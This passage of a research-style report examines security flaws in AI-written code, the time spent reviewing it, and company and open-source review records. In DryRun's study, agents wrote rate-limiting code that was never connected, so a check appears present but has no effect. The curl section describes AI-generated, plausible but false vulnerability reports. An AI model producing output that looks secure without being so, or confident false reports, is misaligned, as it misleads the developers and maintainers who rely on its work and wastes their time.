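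Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, explains in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models handle well-known flaws better partly because those flaws require little context. The flaw can be in a single line, and changing that line can fix it. Limiting requests or uploads requires knowing how much traffic the service should handle, which the code often doesn't specify. Permission checks get harder in a large application because one rule may apply to hundreds of endpoints. The models usually stopped one user from editing another's post, but in Gnuboard, a person who managed one board could also edit boards that belonged to others.

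Both percentages for permission flaws are shares of the flaws found, not rates per line of code or per endpoint, so they can rise because other flaws become rarer. Theori's study included only one large application, and some of its flaws may have come from the code that the AI system rewrote. The study had no human-written applications for comparison.

A study by the security company DryRun also found many permission flaws. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each received no security guidance and built a family health application and a racing game. DryRun's review tool found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests, and 143 security issues in total. All three agents left out permission checks in both applications.

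Some of the flaws DryRun found are easy to miss even for a reviewer who knows what to look for. In every codebase, the agent wrote code to limit how often a user could make requests but never connected it to the application, so a reviewer who searched for a rate limit would find one even though it had no effect. In the game, the agents checked users' identities on ordinary requests but not on the live connection used during play.

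DryRun's final scans found 53 issues, fewer than the 143 it reported overall. The three versions of the game had 21, though the game had started with none. The three versions of the health application had 32, but its starting code already had nine. Later changes may have fixed some of the other issues, or separate scans may have reported the same flaw more than once. DryRun sells the tool it used to count the issues, and Help Net Security doesn't report that anyone else verified them.

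### Traces in real projects

Data from real projects avoids artificial tasks, but it's harder to tell what caused the flaws. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyzes sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Commits (recorded sets of changes) from "vibe coding", where the agent writes nearly everything, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together.

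Projects where people let an agent write everything may differ from projects where they don't, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. The researchers also counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, which did no better than chance at telling vulnerable C and C++ code from repaired code in the test described earlier. If AI-written code simply contains more of the patterns that Semgrep searches for, the ratio will exaggerate the danger.

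Researchers at Georgia Tech instead start with published vulnerabilities, which somebody has already investigated. Their method, which Vibe Security Radar explains, works backwards:

1. Find the change that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced the faulty lines.
3. Look for a signature showing that an AI tool helped to write that earlier change.
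4. Have a language model check that the AI-written code really caused the vulnerability.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 cases between May 2025 and 24 March 2026. In one, anyone could become an administrator of a program called MyTube by registering a passkey, without logging in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports at least 35 new cases for March, up from six in January and 15 in February.

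These totals are certainly too low, because developers can remove a tool's signature and many tools never leave one. The method also works only on advisories with a recorded fix, which were just 24% of the nearly 47,000. The researchers estimate the true number is five to ten times higher. But even a complete count wouldn't show whether AI-written code is more dangerous than human code, because nobody knows how many lines AI and humans each wrote. The rise since January could come entirely from people using AI tools more.

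### Two experiments with the first assistants

To find out what an assistant does to a developer's work, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, randomly assigned participants to work with or without an assistant that used Codex, an early OpenAI model that shares its name with the company's current coding agent. After exclusions, 33 people had the assistant and 14 did not. About 85% of them were students. Everyone could use the web, and they had up to two hours for these tasks:

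- Encrypt and decrypt a text with a given key, in Python.
- Sign a message with a given key, in Python.
- Open a file that the user names, but only if it is inside one permitted directory, in Python.
- Add a student's name and age to an SQL database, in JavaScript.
- Turn a number into text with commas between the thousands, in C.

A sixth task asked participants to display a user's text in a web browser. Perry and colleagues left this task out of the analysis because its instructions were too vague, but none of the participants who used the assistant to add the text to the page made the text safe first.

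Participants with the assistant gave insecure answers more often on four of the five tasks. Overall, their answers were significantly less secure after the researchers controlled for programming experience, security knowledge and student status. Yet they were more likely than participants without the assistant to believe that their answers were secure.

People used the assistant in very different ways, and those who gave it detailed instructions or asked it to write small helper functions got more secure code. Pasting its earlier output into a new request could repeat or magnify a mistake. According to a summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), participants who trusted the assistant less produced more secure code. Distrust may have made them check more carefully, or people who knew more about security may have had better reasons to distrust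 it.

The control group had only 14 people, so each person's answer changes that group's rate by about seven percentage points. The finding that the assistant made security worse is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much worse.

Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They had students write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, with or without suggestions from Codex. Students with Codex wrote at most 10% more serious security bugs than students without it in the same amount of code.

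| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 people, mostly students | 58 students |
| Work | Five separate tasks in three languages | Connected functions in one C program |
| Time | Up to two hours | Two weeks |
| Assistant | Answers questions in a separate window | Suggests code in the editor |
| Measure | Whether each answer is secure | Rate of serious bugs |

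The difference in tasks probably matters most. Code that encrypts text with an unsafe method still seems to work, whereas most of the likely flaws in the shopping list program were memory errors, which can cause visible failures. The students in Sandoval's study also had 12 tests to run and two weeks to fix what failed. Perry and colleagues found only mixed effects on their own C task, which fits this explanation.

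But the smaller effect may partly reflect which participants finished. Sandoval and colleagues assigned 105 people to the two groups, but only 58 completed code that the researchers could analyze. If struggling students gave up more often in one group than in the other, the comparison would be misleading. The study also used a weaker version of Codex than Perry and colleagues did.

In the assisted students' code, 63% of the bugs were in parts they had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. These percentages also depend on how much of the code came from each source, so the suggestions weren't necessarily safer.

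### A repeat with professionals

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, and most participants were students. Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers, who each did one task with Copilot and another without it. This version of Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is also old now, and could answer questions and write whole functions.

One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which lets people give a program access to their account without sharing their password. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that they would evaluate both correctness and security.

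All 44 participants got the encrypted connection working, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 succeeded with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without. But no working or nearly working program in either group was fully secure. For example, nobody's program checked that the server's certificate, which proves its identity, belonged to the server the program was trying to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for a different site could therefore impersonate the server.

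Copilot had no significant effect on how often developers made these mistakes, but it doubled the number of working OAuth programs. An assistant can therefore increase the amount of insecure software in use without making any individual program less secure, because it helps developers release programs, such as the Gmail one, that they couldn't have gotten to work without it.

Nobody in either group wrote a fully secure program, so this experiment couldn't show whether Copilot made complete security less likely. Participants without Copilot also failed, so security flaws in AI-assisted code needn't come from the AI.

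After each task, participants rated the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed with it after eight of the 44 tasks they did without Copilot and three of the 44 they did with it. Perry and colleagues also found that participants were more confident with an assistant, but the difference here could easily be due to chance. Most developers were wrong about whether their code was secure, with or without an assistant.

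### Doubting the code and checking it

Surveys find more distrust than these experiments suggest. In the 2026 State of Code survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The gap between these figures overstates the inconsistency, because the 48% excludes developers who check nearly every change. Results also depend on how the question is worded. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, while 33% said they trusted it.

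*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites an earlier industry survey in which 56.4% of software professionals thought insecure AI suggestions were common. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* summarizes research in which developers mistrusted the security of AI output but rarely found problems in it. Given the experiments above, it seems more likely that they missed some flaws than that the code was good.

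Records of real work show how much code people accept, but not how carefully they read it. According to *SWE-chat*, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases, though only about 60% of what agents wrote ended up in commits. Agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. An agent building the invoice endpoint would therefore be unlikely to ask who may see an invoice, and the developer would have to notice the missing check afterwards.

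*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a change in when developers think about security, based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers. Developers who write code themselves have to think about security as they go, but those who use an assistant tend to leave it until they review the result. The engineers' trust in the assistant depended little on how sensitive the code was. Those who had learned to program before AI assistants existed did not reliably do better in the coding sessions than those who had always used them, though a study of 15 people could have missed a moderate advantage.

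### Asking for secure code

Only seven of the 44 developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues mentioned security when they asked Copilot for help, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. To find out what asking for security could have achieved, the researchers later added a message to 38 of the conversations, asking Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices".

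| Flaw | What Copilot did after the message |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified version of the encryption standard | Fixed 13 of 14 |
| Accepting any server's certificate | Fixed the only case |
| Not checking that the certificate matches the server | Fixed 42%, and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| Storing the application's OAuth secret unprotected | Recommended safer storage but could not correct the flaw |
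| Missing OAuth protections against forged or intercepted logins | Neither fixed nor mentioned them |

The message takes seconds to write, so it is worth adding. But a developer who saw Copilot fix the encryption standard might assume that it had fixed everything else too. One of the missing OAuth protections is the "state" parameter, a random value that ties Google's reply to the login the user started. Newer models still leave it out when nobody asks about it. In DryRun's 2026 study, all three agents omitted it from every social login they built.

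Telling a model to be an expert is less reliable. One participant told Copilot that it was a security expert and got code with all three encryption flaws, including one that made the code accept any certificate. Copilot fixed that flaw only after the participant asked it to double-check the code.

More specific instructions seem to help more. Secure Code Warrior, a company that sells security training and writes such instructions, had more than 30 models build over 15,000 applications. Vague requests for security did little. Detailed sets of rules, including some from other organizations, reduced the measured risk by an average of 54% for the safer half of the models and 34% for the riskier half. The largest reduction was 70%.

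Rules may also work better on flaws that their writers expected. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the feature requests in SusVibes did not solve the agents' security problems.

Paying for a better model does not replace such rules. In Secure Code Warrior's tests without them, GPT 6 Luna had an average risk score of 19.4 and cost $0.10 a run, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse score of 43.6 and cost $8.17. Yet Opus 5.5 shares first place in Veracode's ranking. Veracode grades short tasks for four kinds of flaw, while Secure Code Warrior grades whole applications, so a company could reasonably choose a different model depending on which test it read.

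Developers don't always follow good security advice from an AI assistant. One of Mousavi's participants finished a working OAuth program and asked Copilot to review its security. Copilot recommended encrypting the stored credentials, but the participant left the code as it was.

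## Timed comparisons of reviewing code and writing it

The developer who left the OAuth credentials unencrypted finished sooner than one who followed Copilot's advice would have, but the flaw may later cause harm that far outweighs the time saved. Comparisons of how long it takes to review code and to write it should therefore also count repairs and missed defects.

### When delegating saves time

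Suppose a developer can either write a change by hand or ask an AI for it. Let P be the minutes spent on the request, R the minutes spent reviewing the result, q the chance that the developer rejects it, F the minutes needed to repair a rejected change, and W the minutes needed to write the change by hand. Delegating saves time on average if

P + R + q × F < W

If writing the request takes 5 minutes, reviewing the result takes 20, and 40% of changes need 40 minutes of repair, delegating takes 5 + 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 41 minutes on average. That saves 19 minutes on a change that would take an hour to write, but loses 6 minutes on one that would take 35. Delegating may therefore save time for a newcomer to a project but not for an expert who can write the same change quickly.

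Some developers throw rejected code away and write the change themselves, so F equals W. Delegating the one-hour change then takes longer than writing it if they reject more than 58% of the AI's attempts.

Few measurements of F exist. For *Research Update* (2025), METR staff reviewed 15 pull requests from an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found that none could be merged as it stood, and estimated that repairing each one would take 42 minutes on average. The tasks were large, and the human versions changed more than 500 lines on average.

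The formula still leaves out the time spent dealing with missed defects. Suppose that a serious defect gets through in 5% of delegated changes and 2% of handwritten ones, and that each takes 20 hours to deal with. The table adds this time for the one-hour change. In the middle column, the review takes 15 minutes longer and catches the defects in the extra 3% of changes, which then need repair.

| | Delegated, 20-minute review | Delegated, 35-minute review | Written by hand |
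|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's time | 41 minutes | 57 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Chance of a missed serious defect | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Expected cost of missed defects | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Total | 101 minutes | 81 minutes | 84 minutes |

With the quick review, delegating saves 19 minutes but raises the risk of missing a defect by three percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a missed defect would do less harm than losing about ten and a half hours of work. A leak of every customer's invoices would harm the shop much more than that. With the careful review, delegating is still slightly better, but the review uses up nearly all the time it saved.

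### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested whether AI saves time on real work. In this randomized trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks from their own projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old.

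Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%, so they could not reliably tell whether delegating saved them time. Their predictions were still somewhat informative, because AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they had expected it to help most.

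METR's researchers also watched screen recordings and labeled what the developers were doing, in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% of the longer time is about 11 minutes, or a little over half of the extra time. The share spent on checking may be higher, because the researchers used a separate label for testing and debugging, which could include running the AI's code to see whether it worked.

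Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One task can involve many suggestions, so the share of finished changes they accepted may differ, but each rejected suggestion still took time to request and read. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the code and wrote his own. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

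AI seems to have slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew well. That fits the formula, since an expert can write a familiar change quickly but still has to explain it to the AI and read the result. Developers also said that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay for older data.

The trial has important limits. It had only 16 developers, who reported their own working times and knew when they were using AI. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to how long they had expected the tasks to take, so they may have done more work on those tasks, but this difference could be due to chance.

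The times also leave out colleagues' reviews of the finished pull requests. If AI lets a developer submit more changes, some of the time saved becomes extra work for reviewers, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) points out. The developers did count their own revisions after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but this difference could also be due to chance.

### METR's second attempt

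METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and some used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
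| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR calls the results very weak evidence mainly because the experiment missed the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people.

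Some of the data from the remaining tasks is unreliable as well. Developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. Some also said the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed with and without AI.

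METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than its estimates suggest. The slowdown from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to newer tools, but the second experiment can't show how much time those tools save.

### Timing the checking itself

In its March 2026 study of maintainers, METR collected review times and estimated writing times, which could have provided a much more direct comparison. But it published neither, so nobody outside METR can calculate the ratio.

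Such a ratio would have its own problems. The writing times are estimates, and people in METR's first trial were badly wrong about how long they took with AI. The maintainers also reviewed several models' patches for the same issue, so their later reviews may have been faster because they already understood the problem. The maintainers did reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, which suggests a high q for those models. METR suggests that a future study compare how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch, including revisions.

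Mozannar and colleagues measured code checking on a smaller scale in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022). They had 21 programmers at a large organization spend up to 20 minutes on a task with an early version of GitHub Copilot. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched a recording of their session and labeled what they had been doing at each point.

The programmers spent 22.4% of the average session checking Copilot's suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. About half of their time went to activities that exist only because of Copilot, such as wording requests, waiting for suggestions and editing them. They saw about 49 suggestions each and accepted 34% overall. The average session lasted 12 minutes, so checking averaged three or four seconds per suggestion.

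Some programmers accepted a suggestion first and checked it later, for example because Copilot was offering the code one line at a time and they wanted to see the whole function. After putting off a check, they went on to verify a suggestion 54% of the time. A measurement that stopped when the programmer accepted the code would miss this delayed checking.

The 22.4% is much higher than the 9% in METR's trial, probably because the work was different. In large projects, METR's developers did two-hour tasks that involved a lot of reading, testing and other work besides checking AI output. Mozannar and colleagues had no group working without Copilot, so they couldn't tell whether checking the code took longer than writing it would have.

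In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, falsely labeling code as AI-written raised the time reviewers spent looking at one six-line piece from about 15 seconds to 20, and at a more complex 25-line piece from about 25 seconds to 40. The label made almost no difference for very short or simple code. Some reviewers explained that if a colleague writes something oddly complicated, they assume there is a reason, but if an AI does, they suspect the complexity is unnecessary.

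Reviewers had up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines. Those who used all ten minutes read about 460 lines an hour, more than twice the speed at which reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's data caught over half of the defects. Even ten minutes may therefore be too short for a thorough review.

AI can also make reviews longer when it is meant to reduce repair work, as it did in Meta's trial of AI-written fixes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports that the combined time for review and revisions was 3% longer with the fixes, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial therefore did not show that the fixes saved code authors enough time to offset the longer reviews.

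A review may be short because it is superficial. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 scientists' descriptions of a time they had used AI for programming. Just over half mentioned running the code to check it, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned asking another person to review it. Running a program once is the weakest of the ways of judging code described at the start. The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the methods they described. Most were not professional software engineers, and they may have done checks they didn't mention.

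### Whether AI-assisted code takes longer to change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any time saved by writing code with AI is lost when another developer has to understand and extend it. The study had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of the resulting programs without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each of them a program written with or without AI.

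The median time for the second phase was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for code written without AI. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code, so the trial found no clear effect on time. It also found no significant difference in how productive the participants felt, or in the quality of the finished code as measured by CodeHealth, a metric developed by the lead author's employer, CodeScene.

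The trial had a good chance of detecting a large effect, but Borg and colleagues calculate that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. It took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common. Only programs that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the trial provides no evidence about code that failed them.

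The trial also can't show what a developer loses by not writing the code, because everyone in the second phase was working on a stranger's program, whether or not AI had helped with it. In an ordinary team, the person who wrote a change often fixes it a month later, and usually remembers how it works.

Participants in the first phase finished 30.7% faster at the median with AI, but the researchers had given AI to people who said they preferred working with it. The first phase is therefore weaker evidence about speed than METR's trials, which assigned AI at random.

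### Comparing times at an equal rate of missed defects

Suppose half of an AI's changes contain a serious flaw, compared with one in ten of a developer's own. To make the AI's changes as safe as the developer's, the reviewer has to catch 80% of the AI's flaws, because missing 20% of them leaves a flaw in one change out of ten. R in the formula should be the time it takes to catch that 80%.

None of these studies measures that time. Becker and colleagues relied on the projects' strict standards to keep mistakes out of merged code, and did not count the defects that remained. Mozannar and colleagues timed how long programmers spent checking suggestions but did not count how many errors they caught, and neither did the eye-tracking experiment.

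Experiments on human reviewers, by contrast, lack data on writing time. Tufano and colleagues, for example, measured how long developers took to review programs and what share of the planted problems they caught, but not how long they would have needed to write the same programs.

To fill both gaps, researchers could randomly assign developers to write some changes by hand and review AI-written versions of others, with different time limits for the reviews. They could then check all the finished code for defects using the same method. This would show how much more review time developers need to catch more defects.

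More time might not be enough for some flaws. When Braz and colleagues gave reviewers code with the unchecked number, most never found the flaw, even with a warning and a second look. If reviewers can't reach 80% however long they read, the team needs another kind of check, such as an automated test.

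## Company records and surveys on the workload of code review

A team that receives more code than it can read has to find more reviewers, spend less time on each change, or merge some changes that nobody has read. Companies and open-source projects keep records of who reviewed each change and when, so researchers can see which of these a team did. The records rarely include the defects that reviewers missed.

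### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The company put no limit on their use of commercial coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

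By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. AI may not account for the whole increase. Researchers who compared developers with colleagues in the same month estimated that AI use had raised output by about 46%. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how reviewing changed over the study period.

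| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A reviewer approved it without commenting | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People still did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the starting percentages also held in early 2025, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

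The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether those approvals followed a careful reading or a ten-second glance.

After adjusting for size, the researchers found that pull requests the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The labeled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments. The 20% is elapsed time, including nights, meetings and waiting for the author to reply, so it doesn't show that anyone spent 20% longer reading. The labeled pull requests may also have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

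Delays grew during 2025, then shrank because more changes were merged without a written human comment, some of them through AI review and automatic approval. At the peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, that threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise, so reviewers had not fully caught up.

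### Why flat revert rates don't show flat quality

Reverts, which undo merged changes, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. They might have increased if less careful review had let many more defects through. The researchers take the decline as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out some loss of quality.

Developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes are defective and developers notice half of them. They revert 20 and leave 20 in use. If 80 per 1,000 are defective but developers notice only a quarter, they still revert 20 but leave 60 in use. If the company also merges 3.1 times as many changes, the number of defective changes left in use rises from 20 to 186, while the revert rate stays at 2%.

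A leak like the one in the shop's invoice endpoint could easily go unnoticed, because every customer still gets the right invoice. Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it, especially if AI makes repairs quick. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

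Within a week of merging an AI-written change, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other code. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. As a measure of how often authors had to fix their own AI-written changes, this comparison misses fixes by colleagues and any made more than two weeks later, when a security flaw might come to light.

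### More comments and fewer reverts at Google

At Google, AI-written changes also had a low revert rate, but reviewers raised more objections to them. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) covers code that Google's programmers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's tools record which characters come from AI as programmers work, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished code.

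| Measure | AI-written C++ changes compared with human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Discussions that had to be resolved before merging | 1.92 times |
| Review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

These ratios don't show that AI-written code is harder to review, because the AI-written changes were also much longer. Their median length was 89 lines, 2.7 times the median of 33 for human-written changes, but reviewers wrote only 1.39 times as many comments on them. AI-written code may need fewer comments per line, or reviewers may examine each line less carefully. The paper's methods section describes ways to adjust for size and other differences, but its results section calls these ratios "unadjusted".

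The lower revert rate has a similar problem. AI-written changes contained a larger share of new code, and a fault in new code may be less likely to force a quick reversal because few other programs use that code yet.

Google's records also show a difference in efficiency that revert rates don't measure. Over the year, computing time grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for functions written mostly by AI, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people. Memory use grew to 1.36 times its starting level for the AI-written functions, compared with 1.25 times for the others. The AI-written code contained more custom loops and fewer calls to Google's optimized libraries. This comparison isn't randomized either, but it shows how quality could decline without an increase in reverts, because a function that uses 5% more computing time can still give the right answer and nobody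 has an urgent reason to undo it.

### Review in open-source projects

Evidence from open-source projects conflicts on whether human review is declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyzed merged pull requests from 224 organizations with prominent AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183%.

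People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Forty-two accounts had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, and the share of their work that people reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. When the researchers followed the same active repositories throughout, the share fell to a median of 40%.

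Human comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 36% of the early 2024 rate for pull requests with traces of AI and 46% for the rest. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. They may be right, but longer code would also lower the rate. If a reviewer makes four comments on a 100-line change and four on a 200-line version of it, comments per line fall by half even if the reviewer reads both equally carefully. Some of the changes without traces of AI probably contain AI-written code too.

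Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in another collection of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by coding agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by people.

But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the one who had asked the agent for it. By comparison, 21.5% of human pull requests were examined by only one person. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if the person who asked for the change counts as a reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author. Counting them as the author seems better for the invoice endpoint, because a programmer who didn't think of the ownership rule when asking for the code may not think of it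 when reading the result.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Slow review could explain part of the difference, as could code that adds little value or release decisions that AI doesn't speed up.

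### False security reports at curl

Maintainers also have to judge reports about code they have already merged. The open-source program curl, which transfers data over the internet, used to pay outsiders who found vulnerabilities in it. In July 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities.

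At that rate, the project has to assess 20 reports for each real vulnerability. If three people each spend half an hour on a report, the project spends 30 hours of work per vulnerability, compared with an hour and a half if every report were real.

Leike's point that reported bugs are easy to confirm applies mainly to real bugs. To refute a false report, a maintainer has to work out why the described attack can't happen. A chatbot can write a detailed, plausible report in seconds, so the reporter may spend far less time on it than the maintainer does.

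curl ended its payments in January 2026. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, attribute the decision to a surge of poor AI-generated reports that took up maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings. Without a reward, people have less reason to submit junk, but careful researchers lose their payment too.

AI had also helped curl by then. In autumn 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of suspected bugs that he had found with AI-based code analyzers, and its developers fixed about 50, most of them small. A rule against all AI-assisted reports would have stopped this work by a specialist with tools made for the job, as well as the chatbot answers that people hoping for a reward could submit without understanding them.

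### What developers say about their work

Company records show how many code reviews people do but not how long they spend on them. Survey respondents can estimate that time, but only from memory. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 of them took part both times. In the second survey, 82% said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. The average answer about time spent reviewing code was 3.15, on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much more time.

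The time these engineers reported spending on review didn't rise significantly between the surveys. However, when Vella and Blincoe combined review time with time spent testing and debugging, they found a modest but significant shift from creating code toward checking it.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the doubling of each reviewer's load at the other company. Vella and Blincoe finished collecting answers before that company announced its target and before coding agents wrote most of its pull requests. The doubling there was also in the number of pull requests, and most of the increase for the median reviewer came from silent approvals. If those took only a few seconds each, reviewers could have handled twice as many without spending much more time.

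A newer survey, however, found small average differences between working with AI and without it for writing, refactoring and fixing code. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, how well 26 statements described their work in each case. Respondents reported larger differences in other activities, including that with AI they discussed technical problems with colleagues less, used documentation and debuggers less, and switched between tasks more.

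The two surveys asked different questions, which may explain why their results conflict. Developers who spend half as long writing code might still agree that they write code. Mali and colleagues also had a small sample that included nine students. If developers do talk to colleagues less before submitting a change, reviewers may more often have to evaluate its design for the first time in the pull request.

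*Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners about how they treat AI-written pull requests. Respondents didn't reject them just because AI had written them, but they wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. If these were missing, reviewers had to supply the explanation or checks themselves, postpone the change, or reject it. An author can therefore save time by leaving the explanation and checks to the reviewer.

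These respondents were describing their standards, which people under pressure may not follow. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. The records don't show whether those reviewers already had all the evidence they wanted.

Repository studies also differ on how much discussion AI-written code needs. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code. At the company, AI-written code went through about as many rounds as other code after researchers accounted for the author, month and size.

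### Ways to reduce the load

Many projects have tried to save reviewers' time by adding an AI reviewer. After GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025, Xu and colleagues compared how workload changed for 689 maintainers whose projects used it and 1,902 who didn't have it.

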